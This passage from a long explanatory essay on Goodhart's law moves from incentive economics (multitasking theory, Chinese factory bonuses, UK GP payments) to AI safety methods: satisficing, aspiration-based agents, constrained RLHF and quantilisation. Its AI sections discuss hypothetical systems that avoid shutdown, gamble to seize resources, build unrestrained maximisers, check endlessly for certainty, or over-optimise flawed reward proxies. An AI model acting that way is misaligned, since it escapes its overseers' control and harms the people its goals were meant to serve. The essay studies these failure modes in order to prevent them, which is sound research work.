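The conclusion is this strong only because the unmeasured part is essential. If the value were the sum of the two square roots instead, the fixed wage would produce a value of 4.47 and the 14 hours of hurried work 3.74. A bonus would then beat the fixed wage if it more than doubled the worker's hours, ignoring the burden of the extra effort on him. So the case for weak incentives is weaker when the neglected task matters less, or when workers hold back more effort without a bonus.

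Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a formula for less extreme cases. When one task is measured without error and the other cannot be measured at all, the best bonus per unit of effort on the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of another hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The terms in C come from the worker's cost of effort, and their ratio is the time he takes from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one. If both kinds of work are worth £20 an hour and the ratio is a half, the bonus should be £10. If the unmeasured work is instead worth £40 an hour, the bonus should be zero. When doing one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the bonus should exceed £20. If the measure contains random error and the worker dislikes risk, the bonus moves closer to zero.

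This depends on people doing some of the unmeasured work without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom, discussing teachers' pay, assume that teachers want to encourage curiosity and higher-order thinking to some extent anyway. A smaller bonus for test scores draws less effort away from that work, but it doesn't create the motivation to do it. An employer whose staff have no such motivation gains nothing by reducing the bonus.

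In this theory, an employer can split the work instead of relying on slack, giving the measurable tasks to one person with a strong bonus and the rest to another on a fixed wage. This works if the tasks can be separated, as when different teachers teach basic skills and higher-order thinking at different times of day. It is less useful to a factory owner who wants the same person to make clocks both quickly and well.

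The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits their theory but doesn't test it directly. In the electronics industry, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff instead of independent agents. In fast food, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees have a reason to protect the restaurant's long-term value because they own it, whereas a large sales bonus would encourage an employed manager to neglect it.

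### Giving less weight to data that people can manipulate

The same logic applies to decisions that don't involve pay. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a decision-maker who relies on data from people who want a favourable decision. A college, for example, might award scholarships partly on test scores. Each student has a true aptitude, which the college wants to reward, and a gaming ability, which reflects her skill at studying to the test and the help she can get. Her score is

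aptitude + m × β × gaming ability,

where β is the weight the college gives to scores and m is how easily students can manipulate the test. If all students had the same gaming ability, the college could simply subtract its effect. Because they differ, a high score may come from aptitude or from coaching, and the more the score counts, the harder it is to tell which.

In the simplest version, m is 1, aptitude and gaming ability each have a variance of 1, and the two are unrelated. Once the college has adjusted for the average amount of gaming, the mean squared error of its awards is

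(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the cost of using the scores too little, and the second is the cost of the gaming that they attract.

| How the college sets the weight | β | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the scores | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Re-estimates until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Trusts data from before the scores counted | 1 | 1.00 |

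A naive college, which assumes that students will behave as they did before the scores mattered, does no better than one that ignores the scores. A more experienced college estimates the relationship again from new data, students react to the new weight, and the process repeats until the weight settles at 0.68. That weight is the best response to the scores the college receives, so lowering it slightly does almost no harm to how the college uses them. Lowering it also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative. The college would therefore do better by committing to a weight of 0.59.

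Most of the improvement in this example comes from recognising that students game the test, and only a little from the extra slack. Frankel and Kartik show that when gaming ability is unrelated to aptitude, the best committed weight is at most about 21 per cent below the weight that re-estimation produces. The difference can be much larger when the least able students are the best at gaming. In the most extreme case, re-estimation leaves the college hardly better off than if it ignored the scores, while the best committed weight gives almost perfect results.

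The argument assumes that the college does not value gaming ability. Someone who prepares well for a test may also prepare well for later exams, and if the college cares enough about that, the result can reverse. The lower weight is also hard to maintain. With β at 0.59, a statistician who analysed the latest scores would find that 0.74 predicts aptitude best and advise the college to raise β. Such advice may be hard to resist in a competitive market, where a bank that alone underused credit scores would be at a disadvantage.

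### Measures that are harder to aim at

Frankel and Kartik's college announces its rule and reduces the reward for gaming it. An organisation can also make the rule harder to exploit. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) reviews several ways to do this and the drawbacks of each.

Secrecy is the most direct method. People who don't know the measure cannot aim at it, and if they understand the goal they may pursue that instead. But secrets leak, and people can work out the measure from who gets rewarded. Secrecy therefore works best for a measure used once and then replaced, as when examiners write a new test each year. If staff understand neither the measure nor the goal, the rewards look arbitrary and don't motivate them. Choosing part of the measure afterwards has a similar effect. A manager might announce several indicators and decide at the end of the year which to drop, so that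 gaming any one of them may earn no reward. Manheim warns that this delays feedback, seems unfair, and gives whoever makes the choice an opportunity for corruption.

An organisation can also choose indicators or their weights at random. A school might test one of four subjects, drawn by lot at the end of the year. For a teacher who cares only about her average bonus, this is the same as counting each subject for a quarter, but the school has to run only one test. Randomisation can therefore spread pressure over everything the school can measure. It doesn't help with qualities the school can't measure, and people may resent having their pay depend on luck.

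Using more indicators has the same limit. As Manheim observes, a school that gives reading and arithmetic a weight of 50 per cent each implicitly gives science, art and physical education no weight. Even a crude measure of time spent on art gives the school some reason to keep the classes. But each new indicator needs its own protection against gaming, and testing more subjects does not help if pupils cheat in all of them. The extra tests may also take up more teaching time.

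These methods spread the pressure or make it harder to direct, whereas Manheim's proposal to limit maximisation reduces it. For example, a company could pay salespeople a bonus for reaching a set figure and nothing more for exceeding it. But a set figure can create a new problem. When regulators capped the hours that airline crews may work, airlines began to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could, and Manheim thinks crews may now be more overworked than before anyone measured their hours. People also use measures in ways their designers never intended. Researchers had found a British reading check useful for identifying young children at risk of falling behind, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

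### Bonuses in Chinese factories

The theory of multitasking is hard to test because a researcher has to observe the quality that the employer cannot, and workers behave differently if they know that someone is checking. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) solved this in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* by hiring inspectors to check products in secret.

The researchers ran nine sessions with 126 workers in five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian between 2009 and 2012. The work was simple, such as packing clocks or assembling parts of alarm devices. The factories recorded how much each worker produced, but checked at most 5 per cent of the products and did not trace faults to individuals. After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, while the other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard.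 The groups then swapped. The target was on average 24 per cent above normal output, and the bonuses came to about 40 per cent of base pay.

Output per hour was 16.2 per cent higher with the bonus than with the encouraging letter. Quality fell, but the size of the fall is less clear. Averaged over all sessions, workers made 1.2 per cent of the possible mistakes in the control rounds and 1.6 per cent in the bonus rounds. Hong and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between workers, gives a 72.4 per cent increase in the defect rate. The simple averages mix tasks with different defect rates. The model uses logarithms, and because about a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, the researchers had to add a tiny number to every record. They report that the size of this number does not affect the results. Both the averages and the model show a fall in quality,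 as the theory predicts.

Output net of defects rose in every version of the analysis, so the bonus did not produce Goodhart failure in the sense of fewer good products. Using the simple averages, if each product offers one chance of a mistake, 100 products in a control round contain 1.2 defects. The bonus adds about 16 products and 0.66 of a defect, so it would make things worse only if each defect did more harm than about 25 products do good. With five chances of a mistake per product, that threshold falls to about five products. A scratch on a clock probably does less harm than that, but a burglar alarm that fails to sound may do more.

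An employer who keeps to a fixed wage therefore gives up substantial output to protect quality, but she also saves the bonus. Paying 40 per cent more for 16 per cent more output raises the labour cost of each product by about a fifth. Hong and colleagues did not investigate whether the scheme was profitable.

In factories that normally paid a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0 per cent over the control round and the estimated defect rate by 97.0 per cent. In factories that already paid piece rates, output rose by only 3.7 per cent and the defect rate did not change significantly. The published version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), also reports a significant loss of quality only under flat wages. One explanation is that workers on piece rates were already producing about as much as they could. They may also have given up some quality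 long before the study began, so the result doesn't show that piece rates are harmless.

The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9 per cent above the baseline. The increase came entirely from workers on flat wages, and the statistical model showed no accompanying rise in defects. These workers seem to have had some slack, in the form of effort they were not using to protect quality. The letter was enough to draw on that slack, whereas the stronger incentive of the bonus also took effort away from quality.

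The trade-off also depended on whether managers could see the quality of the work. Hossain and List had found none in an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, where they offered a similar bonus for tasks whose quality was visible to managers. An employer who can easily inspect the neglected part of the work may need much less slack than one who can't.

### When payments to doctors stopped

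Since 2004, general practices in the United Kingdom had earned money for meeting standards in the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a list of indicators such as whether a patient with a given illness has had a certain test. In 2014 the scheme dropped about a third of its clinical indicators. Because this change removed incentives, unlike the factory experiment, which added one, it can show what happens when an organisation moves towards slack.

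Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018), in *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, examined electronic records from 2010 to 2017 at 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients in total. They compared trends before and after payments were removed for 12 indicators, and did the same for 6 indicators that kept their payments. In the first year after the removal, recorded performance fell on all 12 and changed little on the other 6.

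The largest fall was in lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure, where the recorded rate dropped by 62.3 percentage points. Doctors have to record this advice themselves, and they have less reason to do so without a payment. Some may therefore have kept giving the advice without recording it, and some of the advice recorded earlier may have been perfunctory. Laboratory results are better evidence of a change in care because they enter the record automatically. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points, and the rate of controlled cholesterol among patients with coronary heart disease fell by 10.7 points.

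The cholesterol result is especially informative because practices lost their payment for controlling cholesterol in patients with heart disease but kept it for patients with diabetes, according to the list of indicators in Pulse, a magazine for British doctors. A general decline in attention to cholesterol should have affected both groups, so the difference between them supports Minchin and colleagues' conclusion that some of the care itself changed.

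The Jersey Evening Post reported that all 12 indicators were still significantly lower three years later. Thyroid testing was down by 9.2 per cent, and a blood-sugar test for patients with serious mental illness by 37.5 per cent. These falls give little support to the idea that a decade of payments would turn the tasks into habits. In California, screening rates for cervical cancer and for eye disease in people with diabetes fell each year after the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente stopped rewarding the screening, and the losses exceeded the gains made while the incentives were in force. Removing an incentive may thus leave an organisation worse off on the measured task than if it had never offered one, so we cannot necessarily infer from withdrawal what effect weak incentives would have had from the start.

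Performance on the measured tasks clearly fell in British practices after the payments were withdrawn. For thyroid testing, about 12 fewer patients in every 100 had a recorded test. Some of those tests may have been unnecessary, so it is unclear whether the patients were harmed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that doctors spent some of the time they saved on care that had never carried a payment. When CPRD, a research service that holds records from British general practices, described a project to look for such effects, previous studies had examined only the patients and activities that the withdrawn payments had targeted.

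## Satisficing: accepting what is good enough

*Satisficing* applies the idea behind a capped sales bonus to choices of every kind. In an example from Herbert Simon's 1955 paper, a man selling his house sets an acceptance price each day. If any offers exceed it, he takes the highest. Otherwise he keeps the house and sets a new price for the next day. A second paper, from 1956, gave the idea its name and described a simple animal that has to find food before it starves. The animal doesn't need the best feeding ground in the area, so it can survive without comparing all its options.

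Simon expected people to raise their threshold when acceptable options were easy to find and lower it when they were scarce. This suits someone who is still learning what options are available, but it works much less well for a designer with a faulty proxy. A designer who raises the threshold after every success will end up close to maximising the proxy.

Designers of AI systems have used the idea in three ways. A system can look at options one at a time and stop at the first that reaches the threshold. It can maximise a capped reward, which treats every score above the threshold as equal to the threshold. Or it can aim for a target range, so that a score above the range counts as a miss, as does a score below it.

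### Choosing among acceptable options

In the three-output example from Gans, the outputs have proxy scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 and true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.60 admits outputs 1 and 3. The result depends on how the system chooses between them.

| Rule | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0.743 |
| Threshold 0.60, draw in reference proportions | 0.88 |
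| Threshold 0.60, choose with equal probability | 0.65 |
| Threshold 0.60, take the higher scorer | 0.40 |
| Threshold 0.63, any rule | 0.40 |
| Target range from 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.90 |

Drawing acceptable outputs in their reference proportions works well because output 1 is over twenty times as common as output 3 in ordinary behaviour. A system does this if it generates replies in the ordinary way and stops at the first to reach 0.60, which takes about two attempts on average. Choosing among the acceptable outputs with equal probability gives a worse result than leaving the model alone. Taking the highest-scoring output, as the house seller takes the highest acceptable offer, gives the worst result here. The rule serves the seller well because the money is what he wants.

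A capped reward does not avoid the problem. With a cap of 0.60, outputs 1 and 3 earn the same reward, so the choice between 0.9 and 0.4 depends on how the code breaks ties.

The threshold matters as much as the selection rule. At a threshold of 0.63, only output 3 is acceptable, so a satisficer behaves exactly like a maximiser. A system that draws replies until one reaches 0.63 needs 50 attempts on average. If the search lengthens like this, the designer has some reason to suspect that the threshold has risen above the scores of ordinary replies.

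The target range does best, but only because its upper limit happens to fall between 0.62 and 0.64. Someone who could set the limit that precisely would already know where the proxy fails. If the high score had been genuine, the range would have excluded the best reply.

### Satisficers that build maximisers

A more capable system chooses among plans, and some plans involve creating another system. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised this difficulty in a 2011 LessWrong post about a satisficer that accepts any plan with a high enough *expected utility*, meaning the plan's average score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The satisficer could turn itself into a maximiser of the same score. The maximiser should do at least as well as the satisficer, unless somebody punishes it for being a maximiser, so this plan is acceptable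 whenever the satisficer could have succeeded anyway. Becoming a maximiser may also be simpler than working out how to do the task.

Sometimes becoming a maximiser is a satisficer's only acceptable plan. Suppose the satisficer needs an expected score of 6, and a coin toss will decide its circumstances tomorrow. If they are bad, the best it can get is 2. If they are good, it can choose between 6 and 12, and as a satisficer it may well settle for 6. Its expected score today is then only 4. If it becomes a maximiser, it will take the 12, raising its expected score to 7.

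In 2015 Armstrong revised his diagnosis and said he now thought the main problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. If it needs one paperclip and has a button that makes one, it can press the button. It can also build a maximiser of something else entirely, or turn the universe into cream cheese, before pressing the button. Nothing in its threshold defines a minimum, although people imagine that a satisficer will do only what is necessary.

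I think this second version of the objection is the right one, and it also suggests a reply. How likely the satisficer is to build a maximiser depends on the order in which it considers plans, or the probabilities with which it draws them. If it draws plans from the ways experienced clerks settle insurance claims, it will hardly ever come across a plan to build a maximiser, because clerks don't do that. If it searches all possible plans in order of simplicity, it may find one early. So Armstrong's objection is damaging to a bare threshold but much less so to one combined with a reference distribution.

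### The pursuit of certainty

A capped reward has another problem when the system maximises expected reward. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. Making more than a million adds no reward, but the AI can never be completely sure that it has made a million, so it keeps counting and checking to raise the probability that it has.

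Suppose each count is independent and has a 1 per cent chance of missing an error. After one count the AI is 99 per cent sure, and after two it is 99.99 per cent sure. Every further count still makes it more certain, though by less each time. Since the reward doesn't penalize checking, the AI has a reason to put unlimited resources into it.

A small penalty for effort would stop this. At 0.001 per count, with success worth 1, the AI would stop after two counts. But the penalty has to reflect whatever harm the effort does, which makes it another proxy. Alternatively, the AI could accept any plan with a 95 per cent chance of success. It would then have no reason to seek more certainty, but it would again be a satisficer of expected utility, with the same freedom that worried Armstrong.

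### Does satisficing reduce power-seeking?

Many researchers expect capable agents to resist shutdown and gather resources, since both are useful for almost any goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that an agent with modest aims would do this less.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and be killed at once by a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. If these three outcomes are assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a maximiser prefers one of the fruits, and so stays alive, in four of the six possible orders.

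Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule *retargetable* if rearranging the utilities can redirect it in this way. If every arrangement that leads to death has *n* rearrangements of its own that lead to survival, then at least *n* times as many arrangements lead to survival as to death. In this example *n* is 2. The argument doesn't require the agent to maximise anything, and Turner applied it to satisficers in a 2021 LessWrong post, "Satisficers Tend To Seek Power".

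In the Pac-Man case, a threshold does not change the agent's average chance of survival. Suppose the agent accepts any outcome worth at least 5 and chooses among those with equal probability. Death is acceptable in four of the six arrangements, and in those the agent dies half the time. Its average chance of survival is therefore two thirds, the same as the maximiser's. An agent that ignored utilities and chose at random would have the same chance, as would a quantiliser whose reference distribution gave the three outcomes equal probability. The agent tends to survive because two of the three outcomes involve survival.

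The result gives every arrangement of utilities equal weight, but developers do not choose goals at random. It also changes when the reference distribution is uneven. Suppose that one outcome is to accept shutdown and the other two are ways to carry on, and that ordinary behaviour leads to shutdown 98 per cent of the time and to each of the other two outcomes 1 per cent of the time. The satisficer, which now draws in reference proportions, accepts shutdown about 66 per cent of the time on average over the six arrangements, twice as often as the maximiser. A quantiliser that draws from the top tenth accepts it at least 80 per cent of the time in every arrangement. The satisficer is less reliable because it never accepts shutdown when that outcome falls below the threshold, however common it is in ordinary behaviour.

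### Aspirations in place of rewards

Target ranges are difficult to apply to a long task, because what counts as on target changes as events unfold. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that tracks these changes. The user gives the agent an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more metrics. In one of the paper's examples, the aspiration is to buy ten oranges or apples, in any combination, for at most one euro each. The agent never combines the number of fruits and the cost into a single score, and it does not prefer a lower cost once the cost is acceptable.

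Suppose an agent should bring home 60 apples on average. If it goes to a small orchard, its expected total can be anywhere from 0 to 40, depending on its later choices. At a large orchard, the range is 80 to 200.

1. It calculates these ranges in advance for every situation the agent might face, working backwards from the end of the task. With a single metric, the ends of each range are what the agent would get by minimising or maximising that metric. With several metrics the feasible region can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm uses a simpler region inside it, such as a triangle for two metrics.
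2. The agent picks one action on any grounds it likes. Say it picks the large orchard because the path is safer.
3. It moves the aspiration just far enough to fit that action's range, so 60 becomes 80. It also picks an action that errs in the other direction. This is the small orchard, where 60 becomes 40.
4. It sets the probabilities so that the average meets the original aspiration, while giving the freely picked action as much weight as possible. Here each orchard gets a probability of one half.
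5. It draws an action, carries it out, and adjusts the new aspiration to whatever happens next.

The adjustment keeps the aspiration at the same relative position within the range. If the user had asked for 110 apples, the agent could have gone to the large orchard, where 110 is a quarter of the way from 80 to 200. If good weather then changes the range to 100–240, the agent aims for 135, and if bad weather changes it to 60–160, the agent aims for 85. When both are equally likely, the average is still 110. If the aspiration is a range instead of a single number, the algorithm shifts it in much the same way and shrinks it if it no longer fits.

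Dima and colleagues prove that this procedure meets any feasible aspiration in expectation. That guarantee can be weak, since the agent that should bring home 60 apples aims for either 40 or 80 on any given day. They therefore suggest that the agent could prefer actions that make the total less variable.

The freedom in step 2 also leaves room for safety criteria. For example, they suggest that the agent avoid situations from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether by malfunction or on purpose. They also suggest that it stay close to a default policy, perhaps one learned by watching people do similar tasks. They advise against fully optimising any of these criteria, since that would bring back the problem they are trying to avoid. Instead, the agent should choose at random, with a higher probability for actions that look safer. They treat these criteria as optional and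 consider random choice among adequate actions a useful safety measure in itself, because a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way.

I think the criteria matter more than "optional" suggests. In the three-output example, suppose the aspiration is an expected proxy score of 0.62. Always giving output 1 meets it, with a true value of 0.9. Giving output 3 seven times in eight and output 2 otherwise also meets it, but with a true value of only 0.425. If the system chooses, among the policies that meet the aspiration, the one closest to the reference distribution in KL divergence, it gives output 1 about 92 per cent of the time and achieves a true value of 0.86.

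Aspirations can also limit how far an agent pursues certainty. The metrics can be probabilities of events, so a user can ask for a 95 to 97 per cent probability that a parcel arrives and at most a 1 per cent probability that it is damaged. Once the probabilities are within these ranges, checking the address again brings the agent no closer to its goal.

The algorithm needs a complete model of a finite environment in which no situation recurs, and such a model is available for few real tasks. Dima and colleagues report encouraging preliminary results from learning the necessary quantities by trial and error, but only for a single metric. The first step, finding the top of a range, also requires working out how to maximise the metric, even though the agent will usually do something else.

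### Training towards a target score

The closest thing to a direct test of satisficing on language models is a fairly old study of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce replies that a reward model scores highly. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched the line a person had written, and the other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As a stand-in for the true goal, they averaged other automatic measures of the text's quality and diversity.

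They first trained the model to maximise each reward separately, with no penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell, which is Goodhart failure with respect to that score. They call the turning point the *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, so they estimated it by fitting a surface to the results.

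They then compared several ways of using these targets. In the most successful version, the model had to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour while each reward hit its target exactly. The training procedure raised the weight on a reward when its score was too low and lowered it, even below zero, when the score was too high. A version that required each reward to reach at least its target did almost as well, though the intent score kept rising past its proxy point. Both beat ordinary training with weights tuned over ten runs, the same number the researchers had used to find the proxy points. The version with exact targets also held up better than ordinary training when they trained for three times as long.

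Moskovitz and colleagues also tried capping each of the two rewards at its target and having the model maximise their sum. This did less well than the other two versions, which they attribute to unstable training. It may also have done worse because, unlike the other two, it did not use closeness to the original model to choose among policies that met the targets. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but the result fits the example of the three outputs, where a threshold worked best together with the reference distribution.

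The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When the researchers set them 10 per cent lower, the evaluation score improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. When they set them 10 per cent higher, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and the result was again worse.

Finding the right thresholds requires measuring the true goal at least occasionally. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this and reduce the effort with a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run. The search worked well, though they caution that the range of possible thresholds was small, so it may have started near a good answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model, but finds the proxy point in the same way. The researchers train a model without restraint and score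 the results with a second "gold" model that stands in for the true goal.

These results are evidence that stopping at a target can prevent Goodhart failure in a language model, but they come from one small model and one task, with no human ratings. The designer also knew roughly where the proxy fails, which is usually hard to find out.

### Thresholds while a model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) draws on Simon but applies satisficing only to secondary goals. Its method, SITAlign, changes how a language model writes each reply without retraining it. At each step, it considers ten possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and estimates for each one how the finished reply would score on each reward. It then shifts the probabilities towards a high primary score, such as helpfulness, while keeping secondary scores, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. The threshold applies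 to expected scores, so an individual reply can still fall below it.

To support using a threshold, the researchers generated replies to prompts from a safety dataset and scored them with a harmlessness reward model on a scale from −36 to 0. They also asked GPT-4 to judge whether each reply was harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the replies scoring above −12 to be harmless. Pushing the score much higher would therefore have gained little, though this is not evidence that it would have done damage.

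In the main experiments, GPT-4 compared each method's replies with those of an unmodified model. The researchers set the threshold so that SITAlign would do at least as well as that model on harmlessness in half of the comparisons. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3 per cent higher than that of MOD, which maximises a weighted sum of the two rewards. In a test with humour as the secondary goal, the improvement was about 10 per cent.

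However, MOD scored higher on the secondary goals. SITAlign traded some harmlessness for helpfulness, which is an improvement only if the threshold was high enough. Raising the threshold reduced helpfulness, and the gain in harmlessness eventually levelled off.

The more important limitation here is that SITAlign still maximises the primary reward, limited only by a penalty for moving away from the original model. A threshold on harmlessness does nothing about errors in the measure of helpfulness. The paper leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation. The same caution applies to *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), which sets minimum requirements for secondary goals during RLHF. A minimum protects a neglected goal, as the floor under *u* does in the ten-unit example, but it doesn't limit the score the system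 is maximising.

### Telling a language model when to stop

A simpler option might be to tell a language model what range to aim for. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity close to a target while random events pushed it up or down. In another, it had to do this for two independent quantities. After every step, the model received a reward in text form, which fell if a quantity went too far in either direction. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt.

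Both models largely succeeded with one quantity, but with two they often did well for a while and then began to increase one quantity without limit. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini began adding steadily larger amounts at step 31, from 15 to 20 to 25, and by step 99 it was adding 325 at a time. It finished 10,978 units above one target and 3 above the other.

A third task had no upper targets. At each step, the model divided ten units between two goals, each with diminishing returns, so a balanced split was best. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split but gave everything to one goal from step 11 onwards, ending with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint to balance the goals helped considerably but did not prevent every failure.

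The reward was correct, and a competent maximiser of it would have kept both quantities on target, so this was not Goodhart failure. The models failed to follow a bounded goal over many steps. Putting a target range in the instructions therefore does not guarantee that a model will behave like a satisficer. It is hard to say how common these failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose their examples to illustrate them and do not give total scores.

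Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta offer several explanations they have not tested in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*. The models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, which would fit the regular steps of five. Training may also combine several goals by adding up their scores. Giving ten units to one goal would then earn the same total as giving five to each of two goals, so a model would never learn to favour balance.

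Both models were small, and stronger models may not share their weaknesses. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports on a different test of restraint, in which agents share a fishery and must keep the stock from running out for 12 months. GPT-4o mini failed, typically by taking too much in the first harvest, but the larger GPT-4o passed. Systems have improved a lot since then, so Pihlakas and Kuriakose's results are better read as a reason to test for such failures than as a description of current models.

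### Diminishing returns and risk-averse AI

If training lacks diminishing returns, developers could add them. A recent proposal does this for a different purpose, to make AI systems risk-averse. Under *diminishing marginal utility*, each additional unit of a resource is worth less to the system than the last, so it prefers a safe, modest gain to a gamble on an enormous one.

Suppose an AI can cooperate and receive 100 units of some resource, or try to seize 10,000 units with a 5 per cent chance of success. If its utility is the number of units, the attempt has an expected utility of 500 and cooperation 100, so it tries to seize them. If its utility is the square root of that number, the attempt has an expected utility of 5 and cooperation 10, so it cooperates, as it would whenever its chance of success was below 10 per cent. An AI whose utility was capped at 100 units would cooperate even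 with a 90 per cent chance of success, provided it was certain to receive the 100 units for cooperating.

The cap therefore protects better against this gamble, but it makes the AI indifferent to everything above 100 units, so how it breaks ties matters again. The square root avoids this indifference, because more is always slightly better. Both depend on the AI trusting the offer. An AI that doubts whether people will honor it might take drastic steps to secure its 100 units, much as Bostrom's AI keeps counting paperclips.

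Risk aversion also doesn't fix a faulty proxy when there is no uncertainty. In the three-output example, taking the square root of every score leaves output 3 with the highest score, so a maximiser still chooses it.

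## Quantilisation: choosing at random among the better options

In the three-output example, how well a satisficer did depended on where its threshold lay. The designer of a quantiliser instead fixes the fraction of ordinary behaviour that counts as acceptable, and that fraction determines the threshold. If the designer asks for the top tenth, the system chooses from a tenth of ordinary behaviour, however the scores are spaced.

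Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilisers in 2015 as an alternative to maximisers. MIRI's announcement of her paper describes an AI that has to make money on the stock market, with a goal that ignores whether it causes a crash. A maximiser would look for the most profitable strategy, whereas a quantiliser would choose at random among the better strategies that a human trader might plausibly use, few of which cause crashes.

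### How a quantiliser chooses

Taylor's rule takes a proxy, a reference distribution and a fraction q between 0 and 1.

1. Rank the actions in the reference distribution from the highest proxy score to the lowest.
2. Go down the list, adding up the reference probabilities, until the total reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, count only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Discard everything below that point.
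4. Draw one of the remaining actions, dividing the counted probabilities by q so that they add up to 1.

At q = 1, the system imitates ordinary behaviour. As q approaches zero, it becomes more like a maximiser that can choose only from actions in the reference distribution.

In the three-output example, output 3 has the highest score and a reference probability of 0.02. When q is 0.1, output 3 takes up 0.02 of that 0.1 and output 1 fills the rest, so the system chooses output 3 a fifth of the time.

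| q | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Any q between about 0.064 and 1 does better than leaving the model alone, so the designer has a lot of room for error. The satisficer had much less, since moving its threshold from 0.62 to 0.63 ruined the result.

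A language model has too many possible replies to list, but a system can approximate the rule by sampling. For q = 0.1, it could draw 1,000 replies, score them, and pick one at random from the top 100. (Taking the single highest scorer instead is *best-of-n*.) Small values of q require many samples, since a system has to draw about 1,000 replies to get one from the top thousandth.

### Why the hidden cost stays limited

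Suppose each action *a* has a hidden cost c(a), which is zero or more and which the proxy ignores. Let p(a) be the action's probability in the reference distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Because the rule only ever divides a reference probability by q, or discards it,

Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a) c(a).

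The left side is the quantiliser's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of ordinary behaviour. The quantiliser's expected hidden cost is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the hidden cost is or which actions incur it.

In the three-output example, let the hidden cost be the amount by which the proxy overstates the true value. Only output 3 has a hidden cost, which is 0.64 − 0.40 = 0.24, so the expected cost of ordinary behaviour is 0.0048. At q = 0.1 the quantiliser's expected cost is 0.048, exactly ten times as much. This is the most the bound allows, and it is reached because the only costly output is at the top of the ranking.

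Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected proxy score under the same limit on harm. Suppose the designer requires that the system's expected harm not exceed 1/q times the ordinary amount, whatever the hidden harm turns out to be. A rule that gave some action a a probability above p(a)/q would break this requirement if that action carried all the harm. Every acceptable rule must therefore keep each action's probability at or below p(a)/q. A quantiliser gets the highest expected proxy score under these caps by filling them from the top of the ranking downwards.

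The theorem explains why a quantiliser keeps the top of the ranking, even though Goodhart's law suggests the worst errors will be there. Discarding output 3 as well would raise the true value to 0.9. But a designer who knows only the average cost has no evidence that it is concentrated at the top, and discarding the top would lower the proxy score without improving her guarantee. If she knows that the proxy gets worse as scores rise, discarding the top can be better.

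The same cap addresses much of Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might hand its task to a maximiser. MIRI points out that building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilise. If a clerk had a one-in-a-million chance of responding to an insurance claim by building a maximiser, a quantiliser based on that clerk's behaviour with q = 0.01 would have a chance of at most one in 10,000. This limits the risk, but not by enough to be very reassuring for a system that handles thousands of claims a day.

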